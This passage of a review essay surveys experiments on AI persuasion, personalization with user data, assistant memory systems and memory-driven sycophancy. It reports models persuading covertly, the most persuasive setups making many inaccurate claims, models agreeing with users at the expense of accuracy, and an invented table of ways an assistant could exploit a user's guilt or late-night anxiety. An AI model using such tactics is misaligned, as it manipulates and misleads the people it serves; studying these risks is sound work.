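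Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single message. They had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration or teachers' political views in schools, either in a single message or over six turns. In another version, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling method, to draw out people's own reasons for changing their minds. All the approaches had similar effects, of about 2.5 to 4 points, although the two experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points.

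Argyle and colleagues also found that the model made much the same core arguments in single messages and in conversations, and that it offered no new information in motivational interviewing. If information is what changes opinions, turns that add none might be expected to add little persuasion. This would reconcile the two findings, but nobody has tested it by varying the number of turns and the number of claims separately. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between single messages and conversations, but it had only eight results for one format and four for the other.

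Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when an opinion changed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their ratings again after each of the AI model's messages. When they sorted 84 people's responses into two groups, about half the people had barely changed their opinions, while the rest had shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. This division is weak evidence for two distinct kinds of people, because an algorithm told to find two groups will find them even if people vary by degrees. The early shift is more informative because it suggests that someone unmoved by the opening arguments may not be persuaded by the next few.

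Much longer conversations show a similar pattern. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants became less likely to change position as they talked, and from the 21st turn onwards both they and the model were more likely to keep their positions. Prolonging a conversation therefore looks like a poor way to persuade someone. These studies don't cover what happens when the subject comes up again a week later, when the user has had time to reconsider or is in a worse mood.

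Moore and colleagues also let 106 people choose a real decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 then argued against the way they were leaning for two to ten turns. This moved their opinions significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, but the reported sample sizes imply that the control group had only nine people. The result suggests that a stranger can influence personal decisions too, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

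### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

In the job offer example, the most important outcome is whether the woman takes the job, and studies of opinion may be a poor guide to that. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. They told the models to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. Anyone who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and only those who finished counted as having signed.

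The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These figures measure how many more people signed, not how far opinions moved on a scale.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These figures alone don't rule out a connection, because with eight strategies a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

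Better evidence comes from the factors associated with each effect. The amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with changes of opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the most effective for changing opinions, but they increased signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and leading them through growing commitments by 20.6. A model that could combine all the methods increased it by 23.7.

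Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already had. If the woman with the job offer were already inclined to stay where she is, an assistant steering her toward staying might only have to get her to send the email turning the offer down, without any new argument about salaries or rents.

Claim density may therefore matter much less for behaviour than for opinions. Some of the methods that worked better on behaviour are also harder to call fair. A person might be led to agree that animals shouldn't suffer, then to say she would like to help, and then to promise to sign a petition. She may then sign because refusing would seem inconsistent. She may still endorse the petition, as most of those who signed probably did, but the last step gave her no further reason to endorse it. Facts about what a donation achieves are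 easier to defend, and the researchers in the Save the Children experiment used them because such facts had influenced behaviour before.

Both research groups caution that participants were paid for their attention. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. An assistant that someone already talks to most evenings doesn't face this obstacle, which a campaign must overcome each time it seeks ten minutes with a stranger.

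### Strangers and friends

Participants in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues talked only with strangers. The researchers therefore warn that AI's advantage over human persuaders may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor. They cite a field experiment on voting as evidence that relationships matter.

*Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from Outvote, an app that helped people remind their friends to vote in the 2018 American midterm elections. Users chose contacts to text, and the app randomly skipped about one in twenty of them, so the skipped contacts could serve as a control group.

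The comparison was messy because many users stopped before they had texted everyone, and some texted friends whom the app had skipped. In the full sample, 29% of the contacts the app hadn't skipped received a text, compared with 13% of those it had skipped. Researchers usually handle this by dividing the difference in turnout between the two groups by the difference in the share who got a text. Because the gap in texting was 16 percentage points, a one-point difference in turnout would imply that a text raised turnout by about six points. That estimate applies to people who received a text only because the app hadn't skipped them. Schein and colleagues narrowed the sample to contacts for whom the gap in texting was larger and the voting records were more reliable, and estimated an effect of 8.3 points (1.2 to 15.3).

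About 98% of the friends' texts used the app's standard wording or a slight variation, so clever or personal phrasing can't explain the result. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that campaign text messages raised turnout in the same election by 0.25 points. This suggests that the same kind of reminder has a much larger effect when it comes from a friend. The comparison is indirect, because the two studies reached different people and each compared a text with no text, rather than randomly assigning the same message to come from a friend or a stranger. The interval for the friends' texts is also wide enough that their effect could have been quite small.

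These results could help human persuaders catch up with AI, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest, but they could also make AI more persuasive than the experiments with strangers indicate. After months of use, an assistant is no longer a stranger, and even its ordinary messages might be more persuasive. It may still lack much of what makes a friend's text effective. Schein and colleagues discuss social pressure. A friend may ask next week whether you voted, and you may not want to say no. An assistant with memory could ask the same question, but people may not mind telling it that they didn't vote.

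## What personal information adds to an argument

Friends also know things about each other that strangers don't. The standard reminders in the Outvote experiment made almost no use of such knowledge. A persuader who used it could choose different arguments for different people, and several research groups have tested whether doing so makes AI models more persuasive. Their results seem to conflict. In one well-known experiment, giving GPT-4 six facts about each participant apparently made it much more persuasive. In much larger experiments, personal information added less than half a point on a 100-point scale or had no detectable effect.

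Political campaigners call this kind of personalization microtargeting, and it can only work if different arguments persuade different people. Suppose a campaign has one argument about cost and another about fairness. If the cost argument moves everyone by six points and the fairness argument moves everyone by four, the campaign should always use the cost argument, and knowing more about its audience doesn't help. Now suppose instead that the cost argument moves half the audience by eight points and the other half by two, while the fairness argument does the reverse. Using one argument for everyone gains five points on average, while giving each person the right one gains eight. Giving each person the wrong one gains only two, so a campaign that guesses wrong more often than right would do better to use one argument for everyone.

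### A short debate with six facts

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans each debate one opponent, without a judge, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent could see six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them. The resulting 2 × 2 × 3 design had 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

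Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before learning which side they had to defend. The software assigned sides at random. Participants had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage. When it had the six facts, it was also instructed to use them to find arguments more likely to convince that opponent.

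The researchers compared every other condition with debates between two people who were given no personal information about each other. GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%), and human opponents with the facts lowered them by 15.7% (−42.2% to 23.0%), but both of these differences could be chance. The human opponents had to read the facts and work out how to use them within a time limit.

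### Reading the 81.2% figure

An 81.2% increase in the odds of an event raises its probability by less than 81.2%. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an event with a 50% probability has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, and the probability becomes 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), or 64.4%. If the probability starts at 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.453 and the probability rises to 31%.

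According to Salvi and colleagues, the 64.4% is how often GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent, excluding ties. Ties are likely to be common on a five-point scale. If three in ten comparisons were ties, for example, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in about 45% of all comparisons and the human in about 25%.

Neither figure isolates the effect of personal information, because the comparison also changes the opponent from a person to GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal information, and describes the literature as agreeing that personalization is decisive.

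Comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of personal information. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by about 49%. By the same calculation as before, the better-informed GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 60% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Salvi and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). Working back from that value gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 117%, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to a doubling of the odds.

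The 49% estimate is probably too high, as significant results from small experiments often are. With 150 debates in each of the two conditions, an estimate had to reach about 45% to count as significant. If the true benefit were 10%, the experiment would most likely have missed it, and any significant estimate would have been several times too high.

The average changes of opinion were also modest. In a working paper on the first 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the same researchers reported that people who debated another person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side on the five-point scale, while people who debated the better-informed GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. More than half of the difference between these groups therefore comes from people hardening their positions against a human opponent. The researchers suspect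 that people partly persuaded themselves, because they had to write their own arguments before reading their opponent's. People who ask an assistant for advice aren't usually defending an assigned side.

Salvi and colleagues looked for signs of personalization in the wording and found none. With or without the six facts, GPT-4 wrote in much the same style and relied on logic and factual knowledge. The researchers suggest that it used the facts to choose which issues to raise, as the campaign in the example above would choose between cost and fairness, but they call the mechanism an open question.

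### Larger experiments with smaller gains

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of personal information far more precisely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, then had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. The experiments covered 707 positions and randomly varied the model, its training, which of eight persuasion strategies it followed, and whether it had personal information about the participant.

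The researchers tried three ways of using participants' personal information. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. They also trained models on successful earlier conversations, about half of which included these details and nine others, such as age, education, ideology, party and trust in AI. Finally, they trained a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, it could use all these details to choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies.

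Without personal information, conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Most of the other changes the researchers tested had larger effects.

| Change to the AI | Added persuasive effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
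| Reward model that picks replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Reward model that picks replies, open-source models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |

The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, about eight times the gain from personal information, although OpenAI had apparently changed only the later stages of training. Across the persuasion strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so personal information added roughly as much as one or two more claims.

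The methods behind these larger gains tended to reduce accuracy. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal information moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims made were inaccurate. Someone building a manipulative political chatbot would evidently gain more from training it to produce many claims, some of them false, than from buying data about its users.

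### When tailoring makes a message worse

Personal information has a better chance of making a difference in a single message, because the model has no replies to learn from. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as their religion, occupation and party. Most participants then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written for them using one to nine of these facts. Others read a generic message or one based on deliberately wrong facts, and a control group read nothing. GPT-4 had instructions not to mention the facts openly.

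| Issue | Generic message (points) | Message using correct facts (points) | Message using wrong facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message did at least as well as the personalized one. It did significantly better on China and NATO. Renewable energy was a weak test of the difference because nearly everyone already supported it.

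GPT-4 did adapt its messages to the personal facts it was given. If it had ignored them, wrong facts would have made no difference, but on NATO they made its messages almost five points less persuasive than correct ones did. Even so, messages based on correct facts were no more persuasive than messages written without any. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people of a given age, faith or party think, or reduced a varied group to its most typical opinion. A message written for the typical Democrat may put off an individual Democrat, a risk that a generic message avoids. The researchers also mention a simpler possibility, that the best argument for a policy depends little on who reads it.

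Using more facts hardly helped. Each additional fact was associated with an extra 0.13 points, which could be chance. Even if the effect is real, going from one fact to nine would add only about one point.

Argyle and colleagues made a similar comparison in the experiments described earlier. GPT-4 wrote either a generic message or one tailored to the reader, based on their answers about matters such as religion, marital status, income, occupation and home town. Again, the tailored messages had no clear advantage. The researchers found that the two kinds of message differed in presentation but made largely the same core arguments, which would explain why tailoring added so little. Having the same details also gave GPT-4 no clear advantage when it argued with people over six turns.

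These two results don't contradict the half-point gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would probably have missed a smaller one. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages using correct facts were 1.4 points less persuasive than generic ones, but the reported P value of 0.226 implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8, which includes a true benefit of 0.43 points. Three of the four experiments are therefore consistent with a small positive effect, and the lower end of the interval for Salvi and colleagues' result is close to it.

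### Matching a message to someone's personality

Age and party are only rough clues to what persuades a person, and some researchers think psychological traits are better ones. Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested this in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). According to the summary by Salvi and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than untailored ones in several domains.

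Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had ChatGPT rephrase political advertisements to suit the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The matched advertisements were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. Simchon and colleagues point out that software can infer personality from the text people read, so an automated system could target individual vulnerabilities without human input.

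In a letter to the journal that had published Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, Teeny and Matz warned against taking it as conclusive evidence that AI can't make personalized persuasion work better. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and thought their result might be a lower bound. Both sides therefore accept that personalization could help, and differ mainly over how much and with what information.

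Telling people that they are being targeted doesn't seem to remove the benefit of targeting. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which people saw pop-up warnings alongside political advertisements that matched their personality. The matched advertisements kept an advantage over unmatched ones even with the warnings. If manipulation works partly by staying hidden, one might expect a warning to weaken it more than this. Knowing about an influence may not be enough to let people correct for it. Alternatively, matched advertisements may appeal to things people really care about, so that they see nothing to correct. The second explanation would make the advertisements less manipulative, but measurements of persuasion can't separate the two.

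### Explanations for the disagreement

Limited personal information, the most obvious explanation for the weak results, doesn't account for all of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models each participant's explanation of their view, which should help a model argue about that view more than a personality score would. In their first experiment, this made no measurable difference in the first conversation and added 0.62 points in the second.

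Their comparison group may help explain this. A model that starts a conversation without personal information soon gets some from the participant's replies. Someone who answers an argument for lower taxes by worrying about hospitals has shown the model what to talk about next. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much advance information adds to what the model can learn during the conversation. In Salvi and colleagues' debates the participants replied too, but they were defending a side the software had assigned them, so their replies may have revealed less about what they thought. That would make the six facts more valuable, though facts of this sort reveal little about anyone's opinion on school uniforms.

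The length of the replies could also affect how much personal information helps. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage. It had room for only a few arguments, so choosing the right ones for each participant might have made a real difference. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation is likely to address the listener's main concern without knowing what it is. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying length and personal information together. It also fits poorly with Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, where personal information did not help even with a limit of 200 words.

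Salvi and colleagues' results fit the idea that personal information helps only when the generic argument is weak. The generic GPT-4 in their experiment was a weak persuader, and its opponents on average moved slightly away from its position. But the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues don't show this pattern. Personal information added 0.77 points for the highly persuasive commercial models in their third experiment and only 0.06 for weaker open-source models in the first. The intervals overlap, so this doesn't prove that more persuasive models benefit more from personal information, but there is no sign that they benefit less.

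Results also depend on the topic. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal information had a clear advantage over human opponents on topics where people hold weak or moderate opinions. On topics where opinions are strong, the estimate was lower and uncertain (64.2%, −14.7% to 216.1%). The four issues in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment gave four different patterns. A study of 30 topics or four issues can easily end up with ones where personal information happens to help or hurt, whereas an average over 707 positions hides such differences.

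Some of the disagreement may also come from what researchers measure, because people may feel that a message suits them without being more persuaded by it. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, participants were 4.3 percentage points more likely to say that a message would appeal to someone somewhat similar to them when GPT-4 had written it using correct facts about them, but these messages were no more persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which studied conversations about charitable giving, an AI's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it. These changes had no consistent effect on donations.

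Pooling studies hasn't settled whether personal information makes an AI's arguments more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that language models outperformed humans in appeals for donations across levels of personalization. Because that result compares AI with people, it doesn't show whether, or how much, personal information helped the AI.

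Of these explanations, chance and the choice of comparison probably account for most of the gap. The 81.2% figure includes the difference between GPT-4 and a human opponent, and the direct comparison used 300 debates and barely reached significance. The 0.43-point estimate comes from about 91,000 conversations and is the best available guide for political opinions and the kinds of information these experiments used. An effect of that size could matter to a campaign that talks to millions of people, but it wouldn't be noticeable in any one conversation.

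### An assistant that knows more than six facts

The debaters described earlier knew almost nothing about their judges. On this evidence, knowing each judge's age, religion and party would have made them only slightly more persuasive. An assistant that knows the same details about its user should also gain little from them if it uses them only to choose between arguments about public policy.

The arguments for and against sanctions on China are the same for everyone, even if people weigh them differently, but the arguments about a personal decision depend on the person. Whether the woman in the earlier example should take a job in another city depends on her savings, her family and what she wants from her work. An assistant that knows she has only two months' savings can tell her that six months' probation is a serious risk for her. This personalized advice is fair, and it is likely to be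 more persuasive than a general remark about probation. In the example of two arguments that each suit half the audience, personal decisions are probably much closer to the case where knowing the listener helps. This is a guess, because these experiments mostly tested political messages. The small experiment by Moore and colleagues on real decisions compared persuasion with an unrelated conversation, so it can't show what personal knowledge contributed.

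Personal facts could also enable manipulation that demographic survey data would not. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Salvi and colleagues collected anything like the note about the woman's guilt over her sister's wedding. Argyle and colleagues raise the possibility that background information that is hard to obtain would change minds more than the details they used. People may volunteer such information to an assistant, and some products store it.

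Hackenburg and Margetts, like Argyle and colleagues, told GPT-4 not to mention the personal information it had been given. This made the experiments realistic as tests of political advertising, where voters dislike being targeted. But a user who has told an assistant about her sister wouldn't be surprised if it later mentioned the sister. An assistant can therefore use personal information, kindly or unkindly, in ways that the experiments ruled out.

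In the experiments, the researchers chose when the persuasion took place. Knowing a person well might be more useful for choosing the moment, such as the evening before she has to make a decision or the hour after a quarrel. It might also help to get her to act on a view she already holds. In the petition experiments, what changed opinions did not reliably predict what got people to sign, so the small effect of personal information on opinions may be weak evidence of its effect on behaviour.

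An average can also hide large effects on a few people, which matters when the concern is manipulation. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that personal information helped slightly with almost everyone, or that it added 8.6 points for 5% of people and nothing for the rest. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages using personal facts had a larger effect on people aged 46 or over than on younger people. They found no such difference for gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, and because they checked six characteristics, the age result may be due to chance. Nobody knows yet whether a small group of people is much more susceptible to arguments tailored to them. A manipulator with access to months of someone's conversations would be well placed to find out whether that person is.

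More information can also mislead a persuader. The messages based on wrong facts were half as effective as the generic ones, and an assistant that is mistaken about its user might lose persuasiveness in a similar way. Unlike GPT-4, which had only a single message, the assistant would have many chances to correct its mistakes.

Argyle and colleagues suggest another reason their experiments may have found so little. Background information might matter mainly because of the bond that forms when one person shows that they know and remember another. A stranger who has only read facts about someone can't create that bond by choosing a better argument about immigration. If this is right, experiments that give a model a list of facts about someone it has never spoken to leave out the main thing that makes personal knowledge persuasive.

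## How memory and disclosure build up a picture of the user

Unlike the models in those experiments, an assistant learns about its user mostly from what she tells it while asking for help with something else. The software around the model stores some of what she says for later use.

### Where the information comes from

Talking to a language model doesn't change the model. Whatever it appears to remember about someone is text that the product has stored and added to the model's input.

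A chatbot's input includes everything said so far in the current conversation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that some models can take in more than a million tokens (words or parts of words). The average participant in their study exchanged about 34,000 tokens with a chatbot in two weeks. At that rate, more than a year of conversation would fit in the input of such a model.

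People usually start new conversations instead of continuing one for a year, so assistants also save notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can save details users ask it to remember and others that seem useful. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar system for Claude, which files notes under topics during the conversation and is on by default for personal accounts.

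ChatGPT's newer memory also keeps a broad summary of what it has learned from past chats. OpenAI calls the background process that maintains this summary "dreaming", according to the technology news site Thurrott. Users can read and correct a version of the summary, but OpenAI warns that this version may leave out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

Both assistants can also look up old conversations. Claude searches them for passages relevant to the current request and adds those to its input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval can bring back a remark that didn't seem important when the user made it. For example, if a user mentions a wedding, the assistant could retrieve her passing comment about her sister's wedding from months earlier.

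Connected accounts give an assistant information that the user never typed into a chat. Google's Personal Intelligence feature, launched in the United States in January 2026, lets its Gemini assistant use a subscriber's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes buying tyres for the family minivan. Gemini suggested an all-weather set because it had found road trips to Oklahoma in his photos, and it read his number plate from another picture. ChatGPT can also use Gmail and, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), iCloud mail and calendars from 27 October. If the woman with the job offer connected her inbox, the assistant could read her sister's emails as well as her own account of the missed wedding.

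Providers limit what they store about sensitive subjects. By default, Claude's memory leaves out health, religion, politics and similar topics, and it never keeps criminal history or financial account numbers. Gemini's app connections are off by default. These rules mostly follow the categories of privacy law, which don't match what a manipulator would find useful. For example, guilt about a sister's wedding doesn't obviously fall into any of these categories, and Anthropic lists the people in a user's life among what Claude normally remembers.

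### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about real users. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in total.

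Only 84 of these entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", and nearly half of the 65 users wrote mainly in languages other than English, so the search may have missed some. Even if requests were twice as common as the search found, ChatGPT would still have created more than 90% of the entries unprompted.

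Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR, such as names or economic circumstances. Read literally, the law covers any information about an identifiable person, which would include most of the entries, so the 28% must reflect a narrower reading. The figure is also imprecise, because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. About 7% of entries contained data that the law specially protects, most often about health. Thirty-five percent of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such information unless asked.

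Psychological information, which is more relevant to persuasion, appeared in 52% of entries. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions, and another a user's loneliness despite having friends and family. A third noted that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. Most were less intimate. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that included ordinary preferences, and the researchers also classed as psychological a user's remark that their hair looked like a basket of bananas.

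ChatGPT's memory has changed since these people donated their data. OpenAI lists three generations of the system, and the latest began replacing the list of separate entries in June 2026. The study's percentages therefore describe the older design, and the newer one draws on more of the user's history. To estimate what a less selective system might collect, Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking. They applied these models both to the requests ChatGPT had used and to requests from which it had saved nothing. The share of notes with personal data rose to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological information to between 55% and 59%. The requests from which ChatGPT had saved nothing were apparently about as revealing as the ones it had used.

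### Six facts and a month of requests

If the woman with the job offer had taken part in the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, her opponent might have learned that she was a 34-year-old white woman with a degree and a full-time job who preferred the Democrats. The table shows what an assistant could learn from a month of her requests, which are all invented.

| What she asks for | What the assistant could note or infer | How it could help persuade her to stay |
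|---|---|---|
| A budget in case she loses her income | She has two months' savings | Fairly: six months' probation is a serious risk for her |
| A birthday message to the sister whose wedding she missed | She still feels guilty | Unfairly: hint that moving away would be another desertion |
| Help getting to sleep, several times after midnight | She is tired and anxious late at night | Unfairly: bring up the decision then |
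| Three rewrites of an email to make it less blunt | She dislikes disappointing people | Fairly or unfairly: offer to write the refusal for her |
| Early signs of dementia in a man of 70 | Her father is ill | Not at all: she was asking for a neighbour |
| Vegetarian recipes for two | She may live with someone | Hardly: it might raise the question of a partner's work |

The six facts from the experiment have little bearing on whether she should take the job, and facts of that kind added little even to political arguments. Her savings are relevant, but the assistant could also use its knowledge of them unfairly, for example by exaggerating how often people fail probation when it knows she has too little saved to risk losing the job.

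A fact from her emails can help a persuader without suggesting a new argument. If she dreads writing to the employer, offering her a draft refusal might be enough to make her refuse. Help with planning had a similar effect in the petition experiments, where it led more people to sign. Whether offering the draft is fair depends on whether the assistant would have helped just as readily with an acceptance.

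### Inferring personality and politics

Users may never state some of the most useful information about themselves in a request. Jain and colleagues tested whether models could infer it. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 requests each. Two models then read each student's conversations and wrote one paragraph guessing the student's political views and another guessing their personality. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models declined to guess politics more often than personality, and students generally rated the personality descriptions as more accurate.

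People tend to recognise themselves in vague and flattering descriptions, so these ratings may make the models seem more perceptive than they are. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) used a stricter test, comparing models' guesses from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences with the interviewees' own answers to a standard personality questionnaire. The highest correlation was 0.27, so the guesses accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in people's scores. The models gave much the same answers when asked again, so a stored personality profile could look dependable and still be mostly wrong.

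A persuader may not need personality scores if it knows someone's debts, plans and quarrels. In the example above, only the dislike of disappointing people is close to a personality trait, and the assistant could act on the emails without identifying that trait.

### Stored context and agreement with the user

Memory can change what a model says even when the model hasn't been told to persuade anyone. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Jain and colleagues tested for sycophancy with ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, in which readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

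Each model answered with no context, with a student's full two weeks of conversations, or with a short memory profile made from those conversations. The increases below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Increase with full conversations | Increase with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
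| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a memory profile, roughly three-quarters of its replies failed to suggest any fault, up from less than a third. The profile contained less information than the conversations, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the five models. It came with an instruction to personalize answers, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. They also found that filling the context with conversations that contained nothing about the student made some models more agreeable, and that how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. This looks more like a side effect of how developers build and instruct these systems than skilled ingratiation. GPT 5.1, the newest model they tested, didn't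 become significantly more sycophantic, so the effect isn't inevitable.

When the models explained policy issues such as immigration or taxes, by contrast, the effect of having access to a student's conversations depended on whether the model had correctly inferred the student's views. Access made no difference on average to how closely the explanations matched those views, but the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model had inferred them correctly.

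Later experiments confirm that memory can increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked models about the subject. Models with a memory system deferred to the misconception more than models that could read the whole chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, plausibly because it reduces the conversation to a short note and drops the context. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant corrects her, the note may record only her belief.

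Even accurate memories can mislead a model, so removing bad ones wouldn't solve the problem. *Memadapter* (2026) tested models on questions where every stored memory was accurate and relevant. The models' accuracy fell from 96.0% without the memories to 77.3% with them, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The questions came from collections designed to expose this weakness, so errors in ordinary use are probably much rarer. *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models it tested. About 30% of answers still counted as failures with memory off, though some may have matched the user's beliefs by coincidence.

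Sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean, whereas a manipulator often wants to move them somewhere else. An agreeable assistant may therefore be a poor tool for changing a user's mind, but a better one for getting the user to act on an inclination they already have. If the woman half wants to stay where she is and the assistant's notes record this, it may give her reasons to stay that it wouldn't have given a stranger. Debaters have less opportunity to tailor their arguments this way when they don't know what the judge believed beforehand, as in some of the experiments described earlier.

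### Predicting which arguments will persuade

A persuader with access to someone's history could try to predict which argument will succeed. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tested how well models can do this with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The models had to predict whether a given comment had earned a delta.

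Each opinion came with an average of 784 earlier posts and comments by the same person. The researchers trained one model to search this history for information that might matter, such as whether someone arguing about healthcare values individual choice over collective benefit. They trained a second model to turn the results into a short profile, which a third model used to make the prediction.

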